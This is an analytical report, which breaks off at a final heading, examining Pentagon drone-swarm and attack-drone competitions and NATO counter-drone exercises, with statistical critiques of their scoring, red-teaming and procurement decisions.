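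The harshest selection took place before any drone flew. Companies submitted a five-page paper and a one-page chart, and 108 were rejected on that basis. Some companies may have been chosen for their writing over others with better swarms. A cheap way to check is to invite a few rejected companies, picked at random, to fly. If they flew about as well as the selected companies, the papers would be a poor guide to flying ability.

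No official results are public. The little that has emerged comes from Lockheed Martin (2026), which says its Lion swarm software showed "both offensive and defensive capabilities" at the June Crucible. The company has a commercial interest in reporting success, and it does not report its scores, the number of flights or the opponent.

CDAO has good reason to keep tactics secret, since publishing a successful one would help an enemy counter it. But it could safely publish how many swarms flew, how many runs they made and how many runs failed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Crucible 2 discovered new tactics or was mainly a live demonstration of vendors' drones.

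A quarterly schedule would have put the next Crucible in September, but there is no public record of one. The drone association hosted a similarly named event, Drone Crucible 26.3, at the same base from 26 September to 2 October, but accounts of the exercise don't connect it with Swarm Forge. The Florida National Guard used it for command-post work rather than to search for swarm tactics. The Guard combined drone video and position reports into a shared picture for commanders, linking about 82 devices and eight video feeds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3*.

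The Pentagon has meanwhile reorganized the offices involved. It renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and says existing programs will continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The reorganization may have delayed the next Crucible, or CDAO may have held it quietly.

### Who plays the enemy

Hegseth's mandate covers fighting against AI as well as with it. The January demonstration had no opponent, and its targets were stationary in a column. In the March solicitation, jamming is the main form of enemy action. Defense against drones is optional, and its overview mentions no opposing force.

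Lockheed Martin referred to defensive capabilities, which suggests that at least one company practiced defense in June, but didn't say whether the defenders faced another entrant's swarm, a few target drones or a simulated attack.

At a different event, an Army technology exercise called T-REX, the company showed that swarm-against-swarm defense is feasible. After a radar detected a hostile swarm, a truck launched defensive drones that formed a three-dimensional wall in the hostile swarm's path. When the attackers split up or accelerated, the defenders recalculated their positions to reshape the wall, which held after two of them temporarily lost contact. The operator could also switch the defenders to a mode that locked on to individual attackers.

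The T-REX account describes what the defenders did, but not what share of attackers got through or whether the people flying the hostile swarm were trying to win. An attacker who learned that the defenders always form a wall might send a few drones to draw the wall to one side and fly the rest around the other. In practice, "fighting against AI" should mean finding tricks like this and then finding the defenders' answers to them.

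CDAO could have staged such contests in June. Five attacking swarms, five defending swarms and three runs of each pairing would have required 75 runs, or 15 a day over the five days. The results would have filled a table of match-ups like the one for swarms, guns and jammers, showing which attackers depended on a particular defender's weakness. Three runs per pairing are far too few to estimate win rates precisely, but they are enough to reveal a defense that fails every time against one kind of attack.

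The objection to a live contest is that it destroys aircraft, takes time from other flights and makes it harder to compare companies. Organizers can reduce the losses by scoring a near approach as a hit, though this favors drones that fly close but couldn't have hit the target. The Pentagon has accepted some of these drawbacks elsewhere. The second Gauntlet, in August 2026, had separate lanes where counter-drone systems tried to stop the competitors, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*.

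### The Orchestrator prize

A commander also needs a way to order a swarm to carry out a tactic. On 13 January 2026, DIU (2026), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that took over the Replicator drone-buying effort, announced a prize contest worth up to $100 million for software to do this. The software, called the "Orchestrator", would turn spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles.

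The organizers divided the contest into sprints of increasing difficulty. Companies could enter only before the first sprint, and any that failed a sprint would be eliminated. The first phase tested software alone, and later ones added real vehicles, then sharing of target information, and finally missions from "launch to termination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). Applications closed on 25 January, selected companies had to be ready to start testing within 10 days, and the contest was to last six months.

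Elimination saves money and quickly removes companies that can't deliver, but it also removes good companies that do badly in one sprint. If a capable team has a 90 percent chance of passing each of four sprints, it has about a 34 percent chance of failing at least one. Each of OFFSET's sprints instead let new teams in.

The entrants included SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The defense contractor Applied Intuition led another team and would supply the interface and some of the commands. Noda AI would supply the software that controls the drones, Sierra Nevada Corporation would handle integration, and an OpenAI model would translate the commander's words into digital instructions.

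OpenAI limited its role and did not submit its own bid. People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The company would provide only an open-source model, not its most advanced ones. A spokesperson said that if a partner won, OpenAI would ensure that any use of its tools complied with its policies. Those policies are harder to enforce with a downloadable model, because a contractor can run it on its own computers, where OpenAI can't monitor it or switch it off.

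Several people familiar with the contest, including defense officials, also wanted generative AI limited to translating orders. That limit is easy to apply to an order such as "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", a Pentagon example about uncrewed boats. The software has to identify the boats, the distance and the direction, and a mistake would usually be obvious on a map.

Another sample order is for the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. Before the vehicles can obey, someone or something has to define "threat". If the language model supplies the definition, it has influenced how the swarm will use force, even though it never controls a weapon. If the software prompts the commander for a definition, the model is still only translating, but the order takes longer. The limit therefore depends on who fills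 the gaps in an order, and a contest could test it with orders that deliberately leave terms undefined.

Small error rates also add up. If software understands 98 percent of orders correctly and a mission takes 50 orders, the chance of completing it without a mistake is only 36 percent. If the software reads each order back and the commander catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to about 90 percent, but reading orders back uses up some of the time voice control was supposed to save.

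The contest rules handle lost communications better. Breaking Defense reports that they require the software to work through interruptions and give operators a realistic picture of which vehicles they can reach, so that nobody wrongly believes they have control. Otherwise, a commander might see 20 drones holding position on a screen when six of them lost contact ten minutes ago and have moved. A red team could test this by cutting the link just after the commander changes an order, when a mistaken belief would do the most harm.

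No winner had emerged by November 2026, although six months from the first sprint would have ended around August. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the department says that evaluators run live tests of whether the software reduces the operator's workload and can handle different vehicles, and that it will publish results when the contest ends. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has meanwhile become part of a new task force under Special Operations Command.

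### What a discovered tactic consists of

A swarm tactic is partly software, and the "validated swarm packages" that CDAO wants include both the tactic and the software. A sergeant can usually explain a new infantry tactic to another squad with a sketch, but a unit that received only a sketch of a swarm tactic might be unable to reproduce the result, as in the example of the two robots at the doors.

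Organizers therefore need to find out how much of a success came from the tactic and how much from the machine. They can do so by swapping one while keeping the other. Suppose two companies each fly a flanking attack and a direct attack, with these invented success rates:

| | Flanking attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Company X's swarm | 70% | 65% |
| Company Y's swarm | 40% | 35% |

In the full table, flanking adds five points and Company X's swarm adds 30. A judge who saw only Company X's flanking attack and Company Y's direct attack would credit flanking with all 35 points. The right decision is to buy from Company X and study the flanking attack further. CDAO's rule about mixing vendors should make it easier to swap tactics between companies' swarms.

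A useful record of a tactic would include the number and type of drones, the software version, the sequence of behaviors, the conditions in which the tactic worked, and the point at which a commander should abandon it. It should also include the best counter that a red team found and how long the team took to find it, or note that nobody tried to counter the tactic.

A test result applies only to the software version that flew. Anyone who stores swarm tactics in a library, as OFFSET planned to do, therefore has to retest each tactic after a software update, at least in simulation, and withdraw those that no longer work.

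### From a tactic to doctrine

Specialist schools write most Army tactical doctrine. They draft a manual, send it around the force for comments and teach the approved version. This process often takes more than a year. The Maneuver Center of Excellence, the school for infantry and armor, is finalizing guidance on the tactical use of small drones, and its counterpart for artillery and air defense is updating doctrine on countering them.

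Some lessons from contests reach military schools through the people who compete. Corey Ringsmuth, an "instructor-writer" at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, was one of the Army team's pilots in the room-clearing event at the drone association's Drone Crucible in December 2025 (Herlick, 2025, *Army Drone Team advances tactics at drone crucible competition*). A soldier in that job helps to prepare courses, so what he learns at a contest can reach students long before it reaches a manual, though this depends on who attends.

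Contests can spread tactics even without a clear winner. The association's first Drone Crucible had none, but Rangers, SEALs, Marines and airmen exchanged tactics and spotted weaknesses there, according to Task & Purpose's *No clear winner in military’s first ‘drone crucible’*. The teams might have shared less if a large order had been at stake.

Swarm Forge's packages would bypass much of the doctrinal process by going directly to a combat unit within 90 days. That speed is reasonable for a tactic that an enemy may counter in a month. But every unit could end up with its own package and vocabulary. That would be a problem for a system like the Orchestrator, because "isolate" or "hold position" has to mean the same thing to the commander, the neighboring unit and the software. Doctrine normally supplies those shared definitions.

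Pentagon leaders are now planning an organization that could take on this job. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is intended to become a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Under the plan, one office would guide investment and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Combining testing and training could help units learn successful tactics sooner, but it would also give the people who teach a tactic a say in whether it passed.

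Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat will determine "which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also want each regional command to choose its own mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe need different ones. A tactic that depends on a particular drone may work in one region and be useless in the other, so a single manual would have to separate the general idea of a tactic from the equipment each region uses.

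Before a tactic enters any manual, a unit that did not help invent it should try to reproduce the result from the written description. This would catch tactics that depend on exceptional pilots or on-site help from a company engineer. It would also be expensive. Showing that a new tactic succeeds 70 percent of the time when the old one succeeds 50 percent takes about 90 runs of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With four drones per run, that means roughly 720 sorties, so most of the runs will have to be simulated. Doctrine writers will often have to accept a tactic with less evidence. The manual should then give the number of live runs and a deadline for retesting the tactic.

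## Scored contests for attack drones: the Gauntlets

The Pentagon publishes much more about its contests for cheap attack drones than about Swarm Forge. The Drone Dominance Program posts its rankings and order progress on a public website, so outsiders can see how a scoring system works when companies' income depends on it.

### Four rounds, with orders by rank

The program mainly buys one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike their targets. It has $1.1 billion to spend over four contests, called the Gauntlets, held roughly six months apart. DIU runs them with the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office responsible for test ranges.

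Each round is supposed to be harder than the one before, with more drones ordered at a lower price from fewer companies. The program's leaders told the Senate that up to 12 companies would win orders in the first round and three to five in the last (West and Metz, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Orders should grow from 30,000 drones a round to 150,000, while the target price per drone falls from $5,000 to about $3,000 (War Department, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 2026). The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones in all. In December 2025 it had asked companies for 340,000 (Kyiv Independent, *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow*, 2026).

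A company's rank determines the size of its order. In the first round, companies had to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest 75 days later. Early delivery could increase the order, while late delivery could lead to a lower price or cancellation, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*.

### Gauntlet I

The Pentagon picked about 25 companies from hundreds of applicants, based on written applications, and brought them to Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. About 60 operators from the Army, Marine Corps and special operations forces flew some 800 sorties in two weeks, according to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, which reports a talk by program manager Travis Metz. The operators had two hours of training on each drone.

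In the long-range mission, drones flew toward stationary targets up to 10 kilometers away. In the urban mission, they had to find a target among buildings, sometimes one room deep inside one. Companies could also have their own pilots demonstrate a strike with live explosives. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that this earned bonus points, but Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes it as unranked.

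The score ran from 0 to 100 and combined the two missions, the operators' ratings and an estimate of how many drones the company could make. These are some of the results, from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* and, for Skycutter's order, the Kyiv Independent:

| Rank | Company | Score | Drones ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skycutter | 99.3 | 2,560 |
| 2 | Neros | 87.5 | 2,400 |
| 4 | ModalAI | 77.7 | 2,240 |
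| 8 | Nokturnal AI | 70.3 | 1,840 |
| 10 | Ascent AeroSystems | 70.1 | 1,600 |

Because orders depended on rank instead of score, a small lead could earn more than a large one. Skycutter beat Neros by 11.8 points and gained orders for 160 more drones. Nokturnal AI beat Ascent by 0.2 points and gained orders for 240 more, worth up to $1.2 million at the price ceiling of $5,000 per drone. A gust of wind or one good pilot could have changed either company's score by more than 0.2 points.

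The winning drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, trails up to 20 kilometers of optical cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Skycutter, a British company, developed it with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Radio jammers can't affect the cable, but nobody was jamming at Fort Benning. However, the course ran under pine trees, which weakened the other drones' radio signals. Metz considered this a valuable accident, but part of Skycutter's lead may have depended on the choice of a wooded range.

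Cables have drawbacks too. They can snag, and a drone trailing one can't circle back for a second attack. Being unable to circle back matters less when the target is stationary, because the pilot seldom needs another pass.

### "Would you take this drone to battle?"

After each mission, operators answered questions about the drone. Metz said the answers to "Would you take this drone to battle?" correlated with every other piece of data. If so, that question gives the program a quick test. Operators can also notice things a scorekeeper misses, such as a control menu that takes too long to read under pressure.

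The correlation could also arise because an operator who has just hit the target will probably answer yes and rate the menu favorably. The answers would then mostly repeat the hit record, and including them in the score would count the same success twice. Organizers could check by asking operators before they learn whether they hit, or by comparing the February answers with the August results. Even sincere answers have limits, since two hours of training and a few flights without jamming can't show an operator how the radio will perform against a jammer.

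The operators preferred Napatree Technologies, Neros and Skycutter, in that order, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The same three companies led the overall ranking in a different order.

Officials wrote on the program's website that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", only a snapshot of how the invited companies did in missions that military users had designed. They also said that a capable drone could score below a weaker one that was easier to fly. Rewarding ease of use is sensible for a weapon meant for ordinary infantry. But the Pentagon sized its orders by the ranking, and the missions left out jamming and moving targets, which an infantry company would face in a war.

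### Gauntlet II, as planned and as run

The second round began with a qualifier at Camp Grayling, Michigan, from 8 to 19 June 2026. Forty-nine companies brought 79 drone designs, with 20 drones each. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* covers an industry briefing by Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who handles the program's testing. It reported that company pilots were to fly the drones at the company's expense and that resistance to jamming was supposed to be a major factor. Nineteen companies qualified, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*.

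Each then had to deliver 120 drones with weapon payloads in about five weeks. The rules disqualified any company whose delivery was late or incomplete. This requirement is one of the program's best ideas, because a company can't meet it with a few prototypes hand-built by its best engineers. It works even better if testers randomly choose which of the 120 drones to fly.

Troops flew the drones at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August. Several rules changed between the briefing in spring and the event:

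| | Plan in spring 2026 | Reported after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Designs in the final | About 18 | 23, from 19 companies |
| Long-range strike | About 20 km | 15 km |
| Counter-drone systems | Jamming throughout | Separate lanes |
| Places on the leaderboard | 5 long-range, 3 close-quarters | 5 in each |
| Order for first place, long-range | 8,500 drones | 8,000 drones |
| Total order | About 56,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

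In the separate lanes, the drones faced electronic warfare and controlled live fire, but ExecutiveGov doesn't say whether there was also jamming during the main strike missions. If there was none, the long-range results show only how the drones fly by day and at night without an opponent interfering.

Neros won the close-quarters category and came third at long range with the same drone, so the company received orders for 14,000 drones. Terrill reports that Perennial Autonomy, which won at long range, received orders for 8,000. Together, these orders account for more than a third of the planned 60,000 drones.

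### What 81 sorties can show

DIU counted 1,858 sorties in Gauntlet II, an average of about 81 for each of the 23 designs. If a drone succeeded on 80 percent of its sorties, the usual margin of error would be about 9 points either way. By the earlier calculation, luck alone would produce a gap of about 17 points between the highest and lowest success rates among 23 equally good drones.

The margin of error is wider for any single condition. If 20 of the 81 sorties took place after dark, the margin for night performance would be about 18 points, so a drone that was excellent at night might look mediocre.

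Sorties flown by the same person also have similar results. Suppose ten operators flew each drone about eight times, and a fifth of the variation in results came from who was flying. The 81 sorties would then provide only as much information as 34 independent ones, and the 9-point margin would grow to about 13. Metz acknowledged that the weather and differences between operators had added noise to the first round.

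Under the spring plan, the order for first place at long range was 4,500 drones larger than the order for fifth place. At the planned price of $5,500 each, that difference is worth about $25 million, which is a lot of money to depend on a few points. The Pentagon has time to fly the leading drones again before it fixes the order sizes, since the companies need months to build the drones.

### The drones, the test or the entrants

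Officials presented Gauntlet II as a big improvement. In a post that Harper quotes, they wrote that all 11 designs in the long-range category reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 kilometers in Gauntlet I.

One of these figures counts designs and the other counts drones. A design may count as having reached 15 kilometers if a single drone of that type got there. If each drone had a 24 percent chance of covering the distance and each design had 20 attempts, the chance that all 11 designs would succeed at least once would be about 96 percent.

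The meaning of the 24 percent figure is also uncertain. Metz described a 10-kilometer run with checkpoints along the way, which every drone would have tried to finish. Defense Daily describes four drones finding targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 kilometers. If only one drone in four had the farthest target, 24 percent would be close to a perfect result. The officials' wording suggests that they meant it as a failure, but a published count of attempts would clarify how to read the figure.

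Some improvement is likely, since companies had six months to work on their machines and heard directly from the operators. Performance Drone Works, which won no order in the first round, told Inside Unmanned Systems (*Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*) that it had simplified the steps from unpacking the drone to the final attack because it had watched soldiers struggle.

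The test changed as well, adding night flying and a longer distance, which make success harder. But the plan gave operators four days of training instead of two hours, which makes success easier and favors complicated drones that take time to learn. The average over all missions could therefore rise or fall without any change in the drones.

The entrants changed most. The Pentagon chose the first group from written applications and the second through a flying contest that eliminated 30 of 49 companies. Removing the weakest drones raises average performance even if no drone improves.

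Nine of the 11 companies that won orders in Gauntlet I had drones in Gauntlet II, counting Perennial as the successor to Napatree, whose place it took on the program's order list, and Renegade as the successor to Nokturnal AI, which sold its drone. Four of the nine placed again, and they were the top four from the first round. If the first ranking had no relation to which four placed again, they would be the top four only one time in 126.

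That is good evidence that the top of the ranking measured something lasting, although it may be the company's quality as much as the drone's, because judges weighed manufacturing both times. The lower part of the ranking predicted very little. None of the other five returning winners placed, but Swarm Defense, XTEND Reality and Vector Defense did, after winning no orders in the first round. Skycutter fell from first place, with 99.3 points, to fourth at long range. Some fall was likely, because a winner's score usually includes some luck.

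The Pentagon could measure real improvement by flying some unmodified Gauntlet I drones in the next round, with the same pilots and on the same course as the new ones. It already owns thousands of these older drones. Eighty would cost at most $400,000, which is little compared with an order worth about $300 million.

### Jamming under peacetime rules

Jammers interfere with everybody's radios, so even the military can't use them freely inside the United States. Burkardt told companies that government and commercial ranges both face tight limits on jamming and on radios that hop between frequencies. Organizers must coordinate with the aviation and communications regulators each time, which is slow, and he offered no quick solution. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reported that most commercial firms had no access to ranges where they could refine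 their drones under realistic front-line conditions.

These limits can distort a ranking in either direction. If a radio hops among 100 channels and a jammer blocks 20 of them, the jammer disrupts 20 percent of the signal, which a good radio can survive. If the range allows the radio only 25 channels, the same jammer disrupts 80 percent, and a good drone scores poorly. A bad drone can score well if regulators forbid the jammer to touch the channels its radio uses. A drone controlled through a cable is unaffected in both cases. Organizers should publish which frequencies the jammers were allowed to use, or at least tell the units that will receive the drones.

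Gauntlet II had a serious opponent in its counter-drone lanes. 24 Kanal's *Українська РЕБ глушила дрони на військовій базі США* reports that three companies, including Ukraine's Phantom Defense, provided the equipment. Phantom was not competing to sell attack drones, and it had a strong reason to beat them because each failure advertised its jammers. A red team with that motive is probably more useful than one from the office that runs the contest. The company says its jammers suppressed drones, but it hasn't said how many, which types, or out of how many attempts.

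Phantom also says it intercepted video from some of the competing drones. Such a drone could score full marks for hitting its target while showing the enemy where it was going. Scoring only strikes would miss this weakness, so the judges need a separate score for what an opponent could learn from each flight.

### The reward for autonomous targeting

An ordinary attack drone is useless once its pilot loses the video. The program therefore treats manual piloting as the minimum and gives an edge to companies whose drones can recognize targets or stay locked on to them, search an area with little help from the operator, or fly in groups under one person's control. Burkardt said that none of these abilities was required, but Metz expected that drones in the second round would need either sophisticated radios or enough onboard intelligence to hit a target after losing contact.

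Terminal guidance and automatic target recognition leave very different decisions to the machine. With terminal guidance, the operator picks the target on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. Neros describes its winning Archer AI this way, and Metz said that many successful attacks in Gauntlet I had used some form of terminal guidance. With automatic target recognition, software finds objects that resemble targets. It may only suggest them to the operator, or the drone may attack them.

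How the judges score speed affects which software wins. In the first round they measured strike accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. Suppose one drone attacks the first vehicle it sees and another spends 15 seconds checking that the vehicle is a tank. On a range where every vehicle is a target, the drone that skips the check is just as accurate and always faster. It loses only if the organizers put civilian trucks and decoys on the course and subtract many points for hitting them. Without that penalty, a contest that rewards autonomy will encourage companies to leave out the check.

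### Forty-five days and 60 percent

Burkardt said that feedback from the battlefield changes what a drone needs every 45 days. He therefore argued against companies making every part themselves, because today's best transmitter will not stay the best. West and Metz had promised the Senate an even faster pace, with winning companies improving their drones alongside frontline units in weekly or monthly cycles.

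The Gauntlets are too infrequent to match either pace. A drone that changes every 45 days goes through about four versions between Gauntlets, and troops test only one of them.

The order schedule creates the same problem. The second half of a first-round order was due about five months after the contract, more than three 45-day cycles later. By then the company must either build the version soldiers tested, which is three versions out of date, or build the latest one, which nobody has tested. Some changes are required anyway, because the Pentagon said it would not buy drones with Chinese motors or batteries from the second round on. A new motor can alter range, vibration and how well a camera holds its lock.

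Burkardt answered worries about the pace by saying that the program had been "happy to get the 60 percent solution" and would work out the rest later. He did not define the 60 percent, but the attitude is easier to defend when the weapon is cheap. If he meant that a drone hits 60 percent of the time, two drones sent at the same target have an 84 percent chance of at least one hit, and three have a 94 percent chance. At $5,000 each, three drones cost $15,000, which may still be cheap compared with a tank.

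The second and third drones add almost nothing if one cause, such as a jammed frequency, brings down all three. The Pentagon therefore needs to know why the other 40 percent fail, which a total score doesn't show. Buying several designs with different radio links, or with cables, gives some protection. It also means more manuals, spare parts and training courses for the troops, which Burkardt gave as his reason for limiting each mission to between three and five suppliers.

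### Shortages after the first round

By 25 August 2026, the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered through Gauntlet I. The full orders were already overdue, and only three of the 11 companies had completed theirs, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Some of the delivered drones, including all of Skycutter's, were still awaiting inspection.

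The probable cause is a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese components, and manufacturers elsewhere don't make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. West and Metz had warned the Senate in February that the orders might strain these suppliers. Inside Unmanned Systems argues that the strain was partly intended, because a guaranteed buyer gives suppliers a reason to expand. That may work over several years, but for now units are training with fewer drones than the Pentagon planned.

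The score included an estimate of production capacity, so the delays are also a check on its accuracy. Judges rated Skycutter's capacity as strong, but it was the last of the 11 companies to deliver, according to the Kyiv Independent. They considered Ascent the most ready for production, but it was not among the three companies that had finished by late August. Neros, which also rated well, completed its order in early July and received another for 2,000 drones. Rewarding actual deliveries in this way corrected the ranking better than the judges' forecasts could, bringing Neros's total to 4,400 drones, compared with Skycutter's 2,560.

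The 120-drone requirement in the second round moves part of this check ahead of the contest, but a company can build 120 drones from parts in stock, and the shortages appear at several thousand.

### Gauntlet 2.5

The program then added a round for bombers, drones that drop their weapons and return. The Pentagon planned to spend $30 million on up to 1,200 of them, or about $25,000 each. It invited 17 companies, about half of them Ukrainian. Each company had from 21 September to mid-October to ship six drones to Camp Grayling.

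Ukrainian companies had to get export permits, ship their drones and obtain US visas, which the embassy in Kyiv does not process for business travelers. By 13 October at least four of the 17 companies had declined to take part. The Pentagon moved the event to November and asked companies that had withdrawn to come back. It blamed visa delays and denied that export controls or shipping times were in themselves a factor. Waiting several weeks for a stronger field was the right decision, because winning a contest without the most experienced manufacturers would have meant little.

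Eight companies passed the qualifier, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Picks Eight Finalists For Drone Dominance’s Reusable Bomber Competition*. The final took place at Camp Grayling on 13 November, and six of the eight finalists were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026). Swarm Defense, one of the other two, built its prototype in two and a half weeks.

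A reusable drone needs a different kind of score because its cost per mission depends mainly on how often it comes back. A $25,000 bomber lost on 5 percent of its flights costs $1,250 a flight, and one lost on 2 percent costs $500. Telling these two apart reliably would take nearly 600 flights of each design against realistic defenses, far more than a short contest allows. A Gauntlet can show that a bomber carries its load, finds the target and returns. The Pentagon will have to learn the loss rate from the units that fly the bomber, so the contract should require them to record every flight and loss.

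## Exercises against a live opponent

The targets in the Gauntlets' strike missions stay where the organizers put them, so a unit that has only flown a scored course has had no practice against an opponent that surprises it, deceives it or reacts to what it does. An opposing force can attack at four in the morning while the defenders are refueling, put out inflatable tanks to draw fire, or send one noisy drone from the north while the real attack comes from the south. It can also change its methods from one day to the next based on what it has seen.

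These exercises are more realistic but produce weaker statistical evidence. A large exercise may take place once a year, and early decisions affect everything that follows, so a five-day fight is closer to one trial than to hundreds. Organizers seldom have a control group because they don't repeat the same battle without the new equipment. Safety rules keep live munitions away from people, so umpires or laser equipment must determine who counts as a casualty.

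### Estonia's Hedgehog 2025

All of these drawbacks affect Hedgehog 2025, the best-known recent example. The exercise brought more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries to Estonia in May 2025, along with Ukrainian drone operators. Nine months later, Euromaidan Press' *We are f—* (2026) reported that ten Ukrainians had wiped out two NATO battalions in the exercise.

*Ukrainian troops defeated opponent with drones at 2025 NATO exercise* (Shumilin, 2026) summarizes an opinion column by Jillian Kay Melchior in The Wall Street Journal. According to the column, a battle group of several thousand troops, including a British brigade, tried to attack. A team of about ten Ukrainians counterattacked and in half a day mock-destroyed 17 armored vehicles and made 30 "strikes" on other targets. The figure of two battalions in a day comes from one participant.

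The ten had help, as an Estonian, Aivar Hanniotti, led a joint Estonian-Ukrainian opposing unit of about 100 people with more than 30 drones, according to ArmyInform's *War Doctrines Are Aging Faster Than Non-Warring Countries Can React* (2026). The Ukrainians also used Delta, software that combines drone video and other intelligence on one map.

Whether the battalion claim is plausible depends on what "destroyed" means. If the two battalions had 50 armored vehicles each, the team would have hit 34 of the 100 in a full day at the reported pace. By a common military rule of thumb, a unit that has lost 30 percent of its strength can no longer carry out its mission, so the team could have made both battalions "combat-ineffective" but could not have wiped them out.

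Even the lower claim depends on how the umpires scored strikes. Hanniotti's unit had only about half as many drones for the area as forces use at the Ukrainian front, so umpires sometimes counted a strike as twice as destructive. If they did this every time and the 17 vehicles include the doubling, the daily loss without it would be 17 vehicles instead of 34, well below the threshold. Doubling is also a crude correction, because twice as many drones would sometimes find the same targets.

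The umpires also had to guess what each munition would have done. A Ukrainian platoon commander called Nick said his pilots dropped dummies 10 to 15 meters from their targets to avoid hurting anyone (Kizilov, 2026, *Ukrainian drone pilots impressed NATO commanders during Hedgehog exercises*). Defence24's *Two battalions “destroyed”?* notes that the exercise counted simulated hits as successful and aimed to test procedures under mass drone use.

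Nick's observations of the troops are more reliable because they don't depend on scoring. He sometimes saw ten soldiers standing together who didn't react to a drone overhead. Vehicles in a holding area stood 30 to 50 meters apart, so his pilots could see the whole group at a glance. Soldiers who know the bombs are dummies have less reason to run, which may explain why they didn't react. It doesn't explain the spacing of the vehicles, since a commander decides where those go.

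During the exercise, Nick also asked the commander to spread the infantry out. That was good training, but it made the later days a different test from the earlier ones. Nobody repeated the attack with well-hidden vehicles, so the exercise can't separate the effect of the drones from that of bad camouflage. A cheap follow-up, with no need for an umpire, would be to train one battalion in dispersal for a day, send the same pilots over it, and time how long they take to find ten vehicles.

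Estonian officers said they wanted their partners to confront such weaknesses before a war. David Petraeus, a retired American general, set a stricter standard in remarks quoted by Euromaidan Press, saying that an army has learned a lesson only when it has changed its doctrine, organization, purchasing and training.

### Project Flytrap

Project Flytrap, a US Army series in Europe with British and other allied troops, tests defenses against drones in repeated rounds.

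| Round | Time and place | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 4.0 | Summer 2025, Germany and Poland | From squads up to a battalion |
| 4.5 | November 2025, Germany | Individual operators and new equipment |
| 5.0 | April–May 2026, Lithuania | Squadron |
| 6.0 (planned) | Not announced | Brigade |

Project Flytrap's organizers kept the squad and platoon exercises small to have more control over the data (Collins, 2025, *V Corps leaders share lessons learned on counter-UAS training from Project Flytrap*). By July 2025 the attackers were flying about 300 drones of at least 12 types. Radio detectors could not pick up drones controlled through fiber-optic cable, so the defenders had to rely on microphones or cameras (Defense One, 2025, *Senior officers need more data training, Army counterdrone exercise suggests*). Colonel Donald Neal, whose regiment took part, found that officers from lieutenant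 colonel upward needed training to handle the large amount of data. A vendor's demonstration would probably not have exposed either problem.

Networks are the clearest example of learning between rounds. In early rounds, many sensors sending data at once overloaded them. For round 4.5 the Army introduced a shared data format, which organizers used to find out early whether companies' products could connect as promised, according to Edwards (2026) in *Army enhances C-UAS data flow and interoperability during Project Flytrap 4.5*.

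Round 5.0 had nearly 1,000 personnel and the most demanding opponent. *Counter-drone crucible* (Elliott, 2026) describes simulated engagements near Pabradė between American infantry and British paratroopers. Soldiers practiced massing tens of drones to pin down the other side. Platoon sergeant Tyler Harrington told Army Times (2026) that patrols now have to look up as well as around them, and learn to recognize attack drones by sound.

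Flytrap's rounds are too different to show how much the troops have improved. The 2025 final in Poland paired an American squadron with a British infantry regiment, while the 2026 round used a different squadron, different British troops, newer equipment and forests in another country. The Army's accounts also conflict on the exercise's scale. Elliott (2026), in *Defeating the swarm*, calls 5.0 the first round at squadron level, but Collins reports battalion-level operations the summer before, and a cavalry squadron is about the size of a battalion.

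A small design change, randomizing when a new system is used, would help show its effect. Suppose the two sides fought eight short engagements in a week, and the defenders used a new jammer in four of them, chosen at random. If they won all four with it and lost all four without it, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 70. Eight engagements would be too few to detect modest effects, but they would show whether the jammer has a large one, which is often what a commander wants to know.

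Major Jared Whitaker, who leads Flytrap's technical assessment, told Elliott that "in some ways failure is still success", because companies can fix their products before soldiers depend on them.

### The failures in Alaska

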